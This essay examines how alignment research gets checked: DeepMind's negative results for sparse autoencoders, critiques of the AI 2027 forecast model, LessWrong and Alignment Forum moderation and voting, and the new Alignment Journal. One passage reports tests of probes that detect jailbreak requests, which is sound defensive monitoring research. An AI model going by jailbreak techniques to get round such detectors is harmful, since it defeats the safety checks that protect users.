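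*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a March 2025 forum post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports a test of whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests. Some requests used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training, and the hardest test used jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data. The team expected a detector built from a few meaningful concepts to handle these better, because it should rely less on accidental patterns. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple detector that multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results.

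| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the internal state | Nearly perfect, including on new jailbreaks |
| One SAE entry | Could not fit even the training data |
| About 20 SAE entries | Did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new jailbreaks |
| SAE entries after extra training on chat data | Closed about half of the gap |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Clearly worse on new jailbreaks |

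The last row suggests that the SAE discards information the detector needs. The linear probe was nearly perfect, so this test could not have revealed a small advantage for SAEs, but that does not explain why they did worse. The team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority for the time being, noting that linear probes take little compute and work very well. This was a decision about how one team spends its time and did not imply that SAEs are useless.

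One task is thin evidence for a broader claim, but a parallel study reached a similar result on 113 datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE-based classifiers with standard ones under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. On average, SAEs lost to logistic regression, another simple classifier, in every condition. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead authors wrote that their results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier forum post. They explained that promising results had repeatedly fooled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, so they had little reason to make the alternatives look good.

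The same post criticises most earlier studies for judging SAEs by substitute measures, such as how accurately they reconstruct the internal state. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested one such measure on artificial data whose correct concepts they already knew. Three of the four leading types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts. These studies leave open whether SAEs are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, which linear probes cannot do because they need labelled examples.

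### The AI 2027 timelines model

Forecasters cannot prove a forecast in advance, but they can publish the model, check that the code matches the description, test the model on past data and show how much the forecast depends on guesses. Once the outcome is known, they can grade the forecast against it.

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and nearly a million people visited its website within weeks. The scenario came with a model of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates AI's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The research group METR had found that this was growing exponentially. In June, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist,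 published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The forecasters later replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because less capable systems would be on an earlier, slower part of the curve. That is a fair defence of the curve, but someone who changed only the starting horizon in the published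 code would get a misleading answer.

titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With so few points, a good fit cannot settle which curve is right.

Other problems were plain mistakes. The write-up of the model's second version described fitting a curve to benchmark scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph they had shared as a rough picture of their forecast did not come from the model. The code also exaggerated how much AI tools would speed up AI research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it gave a speed-up of 3.06 times instead of the 1.87 the forecasters had intended. titotal found this last error by running the model backwards and getting implausible values for earlier years.

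Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast, admitted several errors and paid titotal $500. Their fuller answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, followed in December 2025. Correcting the speed-up moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. All the corrections together, including some that another critic prompted, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler version with Lifland's estimates. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

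The AI 2027 forecasters still defended publishing an imperfect model. Lifland thinks that for decisions such as whether to start law school, a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. One commenter replied that if the forecasters choose both the curve and its parameters by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. This objection is strongest when a model produces a precise date, but even then, publishing the model let titotal find mistakes that nobody could have found in an intuition. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz valued titotal's critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

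Kokotajlo's median forecast for a similar milestone, the "automated coder", then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company has reached this milestone if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. The forecasters now rely most on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months until the speed-up reaches a factor of 20. Starting from a present speed-up of s, this takes 5 × log₂(19 / (s − 1)) months.

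| Present speed-up | Basis | Months until automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |

METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, on the other hand, may overestimate how much AI helps them. The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure even today. Kokotajlo was struck that this method, the time-horizon method and a third based on AI companies' revenue all gave him nearly the same date. But he had estimated the parameters for all three himself, so the dates are not independent.

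The forecasters also graded the scenario and found that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace they had described. They had wrongly expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and leading AI companies to have much better security. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, close to the uncorrected model's date for a superhuman coder. If that happens, it will be better evidence for the forecasters' judgement than for their model, because the model's original date depended partly on a bug.

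### Comparison with machine-learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where several anonymous reviewers assess each paper for sound methods, originality, significance and clear writing. NeurIPS also gives authors a checklist covering whether they have stated the assumptions behind each theorem, reported the uncertainty in their results and given enough detail for others to repeat the experiments. For proofs and experiments, these standards are close to what careful forum critics ask for.

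Conference reviewers and forum readers differ more on other kinds of work. Reviewers expect authors to explain how a paper relates to earlier research, which Jenner and colleagues found lacking in Wentworth's posts. Forum readers are more interested in whether a result would help with alignment, and they will discuss an argument about future systems that includes no experiment. Since 2024, ICML has accepted position papers, which argue for a view, but a conference is still an unlikely place for a long report on scheming or a scenario that gives dates for future events.

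Academics often complain that forum work is speculative. The natural abstractions programme is a good example, since it went three years without a major experimental test. In their review of the programme, Jenner and colleagues point out that informal claims are also harder to refute, because a critic may have to answer every possible reading of them, whereas a single counterexample can disprove a precise claim. They wrote the review partly because some junior researchers were too optimistic about the programme's progress.

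Forum writers complain in turn that academic standards reward whatever is easy to measure and defend. Wentworth thinks academics add formal detail to make a proof complete even when it fits reality badly. One of his reviewers admitted adding things to papers purely to make them easier to defend. Substitute measures for SAEs are another example, because calculating how well an SAE reconstructs a model's internal state is easier than finding out whether it is useful. But convenient measures appeal to forum writers too. The AI 2027 forecasters began with time horizons and still consider them easier to measure than the speed-up they now prefer.

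The SAE studies support part of each complaint. Kantamneni and Engels found that earlier papers had used baselines of varying rigour and that surprisingly few had reported negative results. Someone who read only those papers would probably have overestimated the method. The forums help because researchers can post work there that they would not turn into a paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had earlier used the Alignment Forum for replications and negative results that did not meet its own bar for a paper, and it did not consider its 2025 SAE results a good fit for a paper either. But conferences do accept some negative results. ICML published the parallel study, whose results had become more negative as the comparisons became more thorough.

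Kantamneni and Engels could publish the full comparison at a conference and use a forum for their opinions about what SAE researchers should do next. That split works well for experiments, but there is no obvious conference for Carlsmith's report or the AI 2027 model. Outside the formal review schemes that some alignment researchers have tried, readers of such work depend on volunteers to check it. For AI 2027, titotal checked about 300 lines of code in their spare time, two months after the scenario had gone viral.

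## Admission, voting and moderation

LessWrong's moderators have to approve a new user's first post about alignment, and other users then have to vote it up, before many researchers will see it.

### The check of first posts

A moderator reads every new user's first post or comment before it goes live, and software rejects text that looks like it was written by a language model. Moderators used to have to either let weak first posts through for voters to judge or block them out of public view. If they let a bad post through, many people wasted time on it, and it could turn up in search results even after users had voted it down. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes the compromise they adopted in 2023. They reject the post but display it on a separate page, usually with a reason, so that anyone can look for mistakes in their decisions. They say they often disagree among themselves.

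The site's guide for new users lists what moderators look for in a first submission:

- It should fit the basics of the Sequences, such as treating beliefs as probabilities and not arguing over definitions.
- The opening should make the main point clear.
- It should respond to what people on LessWrong have already written about the subject. Newcomers may reject common views there, but should say why the existing arguments are wrong.
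- It should address LessWrong's readers, which many posts copied from personal blogs do not.
- If it is about AI, it should meet an especially high standard.

A submission's strength on one point can make up for its weakness on another. In 2023 moderators spent about 20 minutes a day on roughly 20 posts and comments, or about a minute each, so a submission's opening matters a great deal. Moderators advise some rejected authors to return with a short post on their strongest argument instead of a comprehensive essay, and acknowledge that this differs from academic practice.

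The higher bar for posts on AI dates from a surge of new users in April 2023, after *Time* magazine published an article by Yudkowsky. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, LessWrong's team told users to expect heavier moderation, especially of newcomers. According to the guide, moderators may reject a post on AI if it isn't particularly valuable and its author doesn't seem to have tried to understand the site's culture.

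Of ten rejected posts on LessWrong's *Moderation Log* in late 2024, moderators rejected three as low-quality or beginner-level AI content and three for lacking a clear introduction. Another post asked whether superintelligence might be limited by computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them. Moderators rejected it for not addressing earlier discussion. The question was reasonable for someone who didn't know of any, and moderators direct such questions to the site's open threads, where the bar is much lower.

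There are only rough figures for how many submissions are rejected. One user counted 507 posts that went live in February 2026. Habryka has mentioned about a dozen obviously model-written submissions a day, which would be about 336 over 28 days. If both figures are typical, moderators reject at least 40% of all posts. The rate for newcomers must be much higher, because the 507 include posts by established users, who skip the check.

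### Karma and the weight of a vote

Once Nadia's post is live, its score depends on who votes as well as on how many people do. Users earn karma from votes on what they write, and the more they have, the more their own votes count. They click for a normal vote and hold the button down for a strong one. These are some of the weights listed by jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
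|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose 12 newcomers upvote Nadia's post, and one user with 10,000 karma downvotes it. Two newcomers and another user with 10,000 karma upvote a second post.

| How the votes count | Nadia's post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| One point each | 11 | 3 |
| LessWrong's weights, all normal votes | 10 | 4 |
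| LessWrong's weights, both experienced users vote strongly | 3 | 11 |

The ranking changes only when experienced users hold the vote button down. They can do this every time they vote, although *vote strength* suggests treating doing so as bad etiquette.

Readers can vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from voting on its quality, but posts have no agreement vote. Someone who thinks a comment is well argued but wrong can upvote it and also mark disagreement. The agreement score does not affect the author's karma or the order of the comments. But readers who see that many people disagree with a comment may then downvote its quality too. One user suspected that this had happened to their comment.

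Moderators also curate a small number of posts, which then appear prominently on the front page and are emailed to subscribers. The position of other posts on the front page can depend on their topic. In 2023 a user pointed out that the default settings favoured posts on rationality and on how the world works, so a post like Nadia's would need more votes to appear as high.

### Rate limits

Users with less than 5 karma can write only three comments a day and two posts a week. The comment limit applies even under their own posts, so answering ten questions separately would take four days. Users with karma of −1 or lower can write only one comment a day and one post every two weeks.

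Raymond Arnold, who designed these limits, also introduced stricter ones based on the karma of a user's last 20 posts and comments. At first, a user whose recent total was −5 or lower was limited to one comment a day if at least four people had downvoted them. The four-person requirement was meant to stop a single angry voter from silencing someone, but it often failed because people who comment a lot usually have four downvoters already. For example, if such a user had a recent total of +6 and an opponent with 10,000 karma strongly downvoted two of their replies, the total would fall to −12 and the limit would apply. After complaints, Arnold applied the stricter limits only to users whose overall karma is negative.

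### Getting onto the Alignment Forum

Many of the researchers Nadia wants to reach read the Alignment Forum. Members can post there without review, and the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* warns that membership will not grow quickly. Nadia can submit her post as a non-member, and the forum promises a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if it rejects the post. The post appears on LessWrong whether or not the forum accepts it.

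More often, work by non-members reaches the Alignment Forum by promotion from LessWrong. A moderator once explained that any member could promote a comment, but only eight named people could move a post to the forum. Other members could suggest posts to them. According to the Alignment Forum's *welcome and faq*, the two sites keep separate reputation scores, so someone could be popular on LessWrong and have no standing among the forum's members.

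The membership process has been haphazard. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a PhD student who worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, reports applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. Owen, a co-author who was a member, then contacted a moderator he knew. The moderator suggested that they post on LessWrong and have the post promoted, but they used Owen's account instead, and the student couldn't reply to comments on their joint work. The team answered, in *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, that the moderator had not wanted to decide alone and that the request had bypassed the usual process.

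Another researcher asked why they had been approved. In reply, a moderator described going through a batch of old applications before an event and accepting three or four. The moderator said people usually got in by having good LessWrong comments promoted, being known to the moderator for good alignment work, or attending certain events. The last two routes favour people with connections.

Some users also object to applying the standards of a rationalist forum to technical research. One thought it would be odd to expect people to have read the Sequences before posting about interpretability on the Alignment Forum. A member of the site's team replied that the forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion, and that when it opened, nearly everyone in the field had read the Sequences. He preferred interpretability work by people who had read them, because he thought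 the subject requires a good understanding of probability, causality and the philosophy of science, and that machine-learning researchers often lack some of the necessary skills. He accepted that people could learn these elsewhere. He also wished alignment researchers had another forum, and mentioned renaming or closing this one.

On that answer, the skills are what matter, and the Sequences are one way to acquire them. Nadia could demonstrate the skills by comparing her method with a strong baseline and saying what result would have proved her wrong, as the best work on sparse autoencoders did. But a moderator who has only a minute may look for familiar vocabulary instead, because it is quicker to recognise.

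### Do weighted votes favour insiders?

Established users' votes count for more, and newcomers gain influence by writing things those users like. If established users reward agreement as well as quality, this weighting will strengthen whatever the community already believes. A contributor to *vote strength* recalls that one purpose of the weighting was to keep sudden influxes of new users from swamping the site's culture, though this can also preserve the culture's mistakes.

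The EA Forum uses a similar system. In *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user was dismayed to learn that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Nobody there had even 25,000 karma at the time, so by LessWrong's table the strongest vote was worth 9, still enough to outweigh eight newcomers. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user complained that a couple of heavy downvotes could quickly bury a reasonable comment deep in a thread about animal welfare. A defender of the system answered that it helps keep moderation sustainable, and that they usually think posts that fall below zero deserve to. That agreement is weak evidence, since a biased group of insiders would also approve of its own verdicts.

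LessWrong's moderators take their general philosophy from an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that online communities die when members are too reluctant to exclude bad contributors. In his account, the best writers get tired of the bad ones and leave, which lowers the standard further. This is a good argument for checking first posts but a weaker one for weighted votes, because the check has already removed the worst material, and a downvote on what remains is more likely to reflect disagreement. Arnold acknowledges that people sometimes lose karma for opposing the consensus, though he doubts that this is usually the reason.

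LessWrong could use its own data to test whether weighted votes improve the quality of its rankings. It could recalculate old rankings with one point per vote, find the alignment posts whose positions changed most, and ask outside researchers to grade them without seeing the scores or the authors' names. If the posts that weighting had moved down were graded as highly as those it had moved up, weighting would not be improving quality.

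### The ban of Said Achmiz

Said Achmiz commented on LessWrong for many years, often asking authors to define a term or give an example. He also built a website for reading the Sequences and worked on GreaterWrong, an alternative way of browsing LessWrong. In August 2025 Habryka banned him for three years and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025).

Habryka describes a recurring pattern in which Achmiz asks a question that reads like an accusation, the author writes a long answer, and Achmiz dismisses it as inadequate. In his account, when somebody asks what standard Achmiz is applying, Achmiz denies passing judgement. Habryka guesses that a satisfactory answer takes five times as long to write as a critical comment, so an author would need more than three hours to answer four comments that took ten minutes each. He adds that about three replies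 into such a thread, almost all the remaining voters are moderators and a few very active users whose votes carry more weight. An author whose answers they downvote may conclude that the whole site disapproves. Habryka says he does not look at voting data and is not confident about this part.

Authors could in theory ignore the questions. But Achmiz had written that authors must always answer such questions, and that readers should take silence as a sign of ignorance. Moderators rejected that rule, but most authors never saw the rejection.

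The main case against the ban is *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), by a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 LessWrong posts. The friend points out that Habryka agrees a forum need not accommodate people who feel hurt by criticism, but then justifies the ban partly by how dejected authors feel. Habryka also describes users' complaints about nitpicking without saying that the nitpicks are wrong. The friend argues that even minor errors are worth correcting because readers might believe them.

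One of the disputed threads concerns a 2018 post in which Benjamin Hoffman explained yeast in a way he thought would enable a reader to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz cited cider-making instructions according to which naive methods give poor results. Habryka presents this as one more insinuation against an author, while the friend objects that Habryka never considers whether Achmiz was right. Under the norm of local validity, that question should have been settled first. Still, Achmiz could have been right about cider and have taken up more of Hoffman's time than the point was worth. Hoffman called Achmiz annoying and thought his demands for rigour lacked a sense of proportion. In *three missing cakes or one turbulent critic*, a defender of the decision told Hoffman that his conflict with Achmiz seemed to be part of why he had left, and that the site should prefer Hoffman if it had to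 choose.

Habryka also argues that moderators should punish veiled hostility more severely when they catch it, because it is hard to prove. If they catch one case in five, the penalty has to be more than five times what the offender gains. But when an offence is hard to prove, moderators are also more likely to punish someone who meant no harm, and a severe penalty makes that mistake worse.

The two sides also disagree about whether a milder remedy would have worked. Since 2018, authors have been able to moderate comments on their own posts, and those with enough karma can ban a user from commenting there, as LessWrong's *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* explains. Arnold defends this power because writing for the site should be enjoyable, and because a banned critic can still publish a separate post. The friend thinks such bans were enough to protect any author who disliked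 Achmiz. Habryka replies that Achmiz undermined the bans by calling for social censure of authors who used them. In 2023, moderators told Achmiz to stop doing this and limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. After an author banned him in July 2025, Achmiz and others called the author a coward.

Achmiz wrote this on his own page. Moderators had once considered barring him from other people's posts but not his own, which would not have prevented the July incident. The incident is the best-documented part of Habryka's case, because judging it requires no guesses about hidden meanings. It is also a narrow ground for a three-year ban, because the offence was criticising how an author had used a moderation tool.

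Habryka's larger worry, that Achmiz was driving authors away, is harder to check. Authors who leave rarely explain why, and readers who avoided an error because of a correction may never mention it. Achmiz has said that Habryka misrepresented several of the authors he cited. The number of posts since the ban is also weak evidence, because the residency at Lightcone's campus raised it that November.

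Habryka made the decision alone. He had considered a panel of judges but thought its members would put in too little effort and favour decisions that were easy to defend. He promised to wait several days before banning any long-standing user, and he gave Achmiz two weeks to reply under the announcement. Anyone who wants to overrule Habryka has to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him. Users can still criticise his decisions on the site, and the friend's critique had a score of 70. That suggests weighted voting doesn't hide all criticism of the moderators, but the friend was an established user. A newcomer would have needed a moderator's approval to publish the same critique as a first post.

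## Peer review of alignment posts

When the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, its developers expected a forum to review research faster and more thoroughly than a journal. A later FAQ for the Alignment Forum listed "distributed rating of quality" among a forum's advantages and described it as a kind of peer review. At a journal, an editor usually asks two or three specialists to read a whole paper and write reports before deciding whether to publish it. On the forum, a post is public from the start, and other users may comment or vote on it, but nobody has to read it closely.

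The forum is faster, since readers often respond within hours and academic reviewing takes months. The claim about thoroughness is harder to defend. In its first three years or so, the forum averaged about 4.5 comments per post, and many comments are not attempts to find errors. The number of comments also varies widely between posts. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new academic journal for the field, say that a few online texts attract deep scrutiny while the rest often get no deep expert review. They have a reason to stress this because they are building an alternative, but the detailed critiques of John Wentworth's theorems and the AI 2027 forecast fit their description, since volunteers wrote them about work that was already well known.

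Karma does not substitute for peer review. Someone can upvote a post in a second because its topic is important, so readers can't tell from a high score whether anyone has checked the proof.

### The annual LessWrong Review

Every winter since 2019, LessWrong's users have reviewed posts from the previous calendar year, which are one to two years old by the time the review ends. Users first nominate posts with provisional votes. Anyone can then write a review of a nominated post, and users vote again at the end to produce a ranking. LessWrong printed the best posts from the early rounds as books.

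The delay before review lets reviewers see whether other people found an idea useful, whereas a journal's reviewers have to guess. But it also gives mistakes a year or more to spread. A member of LessWrong's team thought detailed checks might be most useful soon after publication, and broad judgements of a post's importance two years later.

In the review round for posts from 2021, users nominated 88 alignment posts. LessWrong's team listed the ten that Alignment Forum voters had ranked highest and asked for in-depth reviews of them, because people would probably read those posts for years and might base new research on them. The team presented this as a stopgap. It had hesitated to create an official review process for alignment, partly because researchers in the young field did not share standards of quality, and partly because nobody had time to run it well.

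The review begins with nominations, so it mostly examines posts that people already like. A sound post that few people read goes unreviewed, and a popular post that turned out to be wrong may drop out without anyone explaining the error. The final vote also combines different judgements into one number. A reader might vote for a post because it introduced a useful term, even if its main argument failed.

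### A trial of in-depth reviews

In 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret tried something closer to academic review. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, they set out to learn what peer review for alignment would look like by doing it. They had noticed that people tended to comment on posts close to their own research, or to use a post as a prompt for their own ideas. They planned to review a varied selection in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and eventually write guidelines for an official process. The posts they reviewed included a thought experiment by Daniel Kokotajlo about what AI developers could build with a trillion times more computing power.

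When the three volunteers asked for suggestions, people wanted reviews for different reasons. One researcher thought most posts should remain a place for unfinished ideas, but wanted authors to be able to declare a post ready and invite everyone to attack it. He would accept "true but not useful" as an objection, even to a correct proof. Another person recommended starting with the posts that had the most karma, because a flaw in those would mislead the most readers. Several authors wanted someone to respond to work that had received little or no feedback. Three volunteers could hardly meet all these requests, and reviewing the most popular posts would not have helped the authors whose work had been neglected.

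One commenter warned that the prospect of public review might upset some authors and discourage them from writing. Shimi's team replied that anyone who publishes on an open forum should welcome a thoughtful public review, but agreed it would be good to tell authors beforehand. The trial did not lead to an official process, and nearly two years later LessWrong's team was still asking for ideas on how to set one up.

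### Would forum reviewers find the mistakes?

In its call for reviews of the 2021 posts, the team said it had discussed the need for more review with people including Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Buck Shlegeris. Shah replied that he had often complained about alignment posts that were confused or stated points without arguing for them, but he doubted reviews would help. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing, whereas he usually found comments on the details more useful. He also thought typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. Shlegeris was similarly pessimistic about reviews.

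Shah wrote that reviewers would need to reason better than the authors. Another commenter pointed out that they only need to make different mistakes, and Shah agreed but still expected reviewers to miss the problems. Suppose a draft contains ten errors and its author finds eight. A reviewer who finds half of all errors, independently of the author, will on average find one of the remaining two. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the author could miss both, even if they are the better researcher. This favours including reviewers who learned their subject outside LessWrong.

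Someone else suggested that each review should have one part on whether the work matters and another on whether its details are right. The commenter said that forum discussions contain plenty about importance and little about details. Shah said that academic reviewers concentrate on details. On importance, they usually just confirm that a paper says something new about a problem their field already considers important. Alignment researchers cannot do this as easily because they disagree about which problems are important. Shah estimated that he had spent about six months debating these disagreements, and thought the main difficulty was finding an approach that would make progress.

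Shah also explained why so little expert criticism is public. He regularly gave authors private feedback on their papers. Publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, turning a three-hour review into a thirty-hour one, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

A member of LessWrong's team called it self-defeating to complain about the quality of posts and also distrust any review process. The team member argued that Shah and Shlegeris presumably thought they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, so they could write good reviews themselves, but accepted that they might have better uses for their time. The basic problem remains that everyone benefits from a careful public review, while the reviewer does nearly all the work.

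### Why researchers avoided existing journals and conferences

Alignment researchers could have sent their work to academic reviewers instead. In the same discussion, Seb Farquhar, a machine-learning researcher, gave four reasons why many did not:

- Academic venues are slow, and authors consider a decision within about four months good.
- They have few reviewers who know alignment, so the reviews often complain about side issues.
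- Many reviewers put in little effort.
- Many alignment researchers have never learned to write the kind of paper that machine-learning conferences accept, and a bad first experience puts them off.

An independent researcher confirmed the last point, saying the gap felt too large to cross without an academic collaborator. Farquhar replied that PhD students spend much of their first year or two learning to write such papers, and that a lot of what they learn is useful.

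Some people had told Farquhar there was no problem to solve, because alignment researchers already send drafts to colleagues and get comments on the forum. He thought there probably was one, because criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use, so authors will ask for less of it than they need. He was particularly worried that groups of researchers would each feel good about their own work without answering the others' concerns, and that a sense of urgency would lead people to make careless and very harmful mistakes.

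His remedy was a well-funded journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week, and return the first reviews within about two weeks. He also imagined a prediction market on each paper's eventual influence, which would give more weight to reviewers whose bets made money. The market would be hard to settle because "influence" has no agreed measure, and it would reward reviewers for predicting what becomes popular as well as what is right.

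Another participant thought LessWrong was probably worse than academic publishing for AI safety research, but opposed a separate journal because it would give researchers one more place to follow. The participant wanted structured reviews on the forum itself, with review ratings instead of karma determining which posts readers see. Others had proposed a journal or conference to colleagues, but nobody had started one, mostly because everyone was busy and did not know how.

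### What outsiders have found

Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected about 6,000 alignment texts for *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). Their figures indicate how much of the field's writing appeared outside academic channels at the time.

| Kind of text | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | 35% |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | 22% |
| Papers on arXiv, a preprint server | 707 | 12% |
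| Wiki entries | 582 | 10% |
| Transcripts of lectures and interviews | 494 | 8% |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 | 7% |
| Other full-length papers | 372 | 6% |
| Books | 23 | 0.4% |

Forum posts outnumbered full-length papers by about two to one. But a post can be a few paragraphs long, and a paper may report a year's work, so the table does not measure how much research each channel carried. It also does not show how many of the papers were peer reviewed, since arXiv does not require peer review. The balance has also changed since 2022. According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, far more alignment and safety research now takes place at AI companies and machine-learning conferences. They add that mathematical and conceptual work on long-term problems still has no good academic home, and much of it is published on the two forums.

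*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines the field's culture through four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. If so, the people who recruit newcomers and award prizes also influence which ideas newcomers treat as established, which is another reason to want reviewers from outside the community. The study does not compare the error rates of forum posts and reviewed papers.

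The philosopher David Thorstad objects on his blog, Reflective Altruism, that effective altruists base important claims about threats to humanity on forum posts and reports that specialists have not reviewed. An unreviewed argument can still be right, but most readers cannot check every step themselves. Thorstad's objection is strongest on subjects such as biology, which have many specialists, few of whom use the forums.

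Academic review is also unreliable. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Reviewers can disagree about a paper's importance and still catch its errors, so this result casts more doubt on acceptance as a sign of quality than on the value of the written reports.

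### The Alignment Journal and its forerunner

Before founding a journal, Riedel and Gietelink Oldenziel practised by running peer review for ILIAD, a 2024 conference in Berkeley with about 120 attendees. They published nine papers from it and were satisfied with the overall quality, but reviewing took more than eight months, twice as long as the academic turnaround that Farquhar considered good. They had assigned each author two other submissions at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the 2025 conference, they offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow, perhaps because no payment or deadline was tied to them.

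Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026 and hoped to receive papers from April at the earliest. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it had opened to everyone in October. Eight senior editors, including professors at MIT and Stanford and former MIRI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, make the scholarly decisions. Paul Christiano is one of seven advisers. Most of the journal's first-year funding came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Some came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports Lightcone, so the journal is not financially separate from the community that runs the forums.

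Its features correspond closely to complaints about forum review:

| Problem on the forums | What the journal does |
|---|---|
| Few people check details carefully | Pays reviewers |
| Commenters may not know the subject | Has editors choose reviewers, including specialists from other fields |
| Votes don't show what anyone checked | Publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper |
| Experts keep their criticism private | Keeps the discussion confidential, but makes the summary public |
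| Academics give little credit for forum posts | Publishes a permanent version that others can cite |

The journal's editors judge a paper on whether its claims are correct, whether it advances a principled understanding of AI, and whether it would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The main claim must still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A theorem can meet this condition, as can a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want more negative results, such as counterexamples and failed attempts to formalise an idea.

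These rules leave out much of what people post on the forums. Wentworth's telephone theorem fits them, and a sharpened version of Joe Carlsmith's counting argument might. Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders probably don't, because the editors decline interpretability findings that lack a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The list of favoured topics doesn't include forecasts such as AI 2027.

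When the journal was announced, MacKinlay said it did not yet plan to publish replications, which he suspected were less important in machine learning than in the physical sciences. Research on sparse autoencoders is evidence against that view, since promising results disappeared when researchers repeated the comparison with stronger alternatives.

**Paying reviewers.** The Alignment Journal published a provisional pay scale before it opened. A reviewer would receive $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. Writing the summary would add $300. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered one week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, and estimated that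 a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

Trials at journals in other fields offer some support for paying reviewers. *Fast & Fair peer review* describes a six-month pilot at Biology Open that paid some reviewers for each review they delivered quickly and put others on a retainer. Editors judged that review quality held up, and paying per review was more cost-effective than the retainer. A trial at the medical journal Critical Care Medicine also found that payment can encourage people to review, but its researchers estimated that offering $250 for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. A small alignment journal can afford more per paper as long as donors fund it and it receives few submissions.

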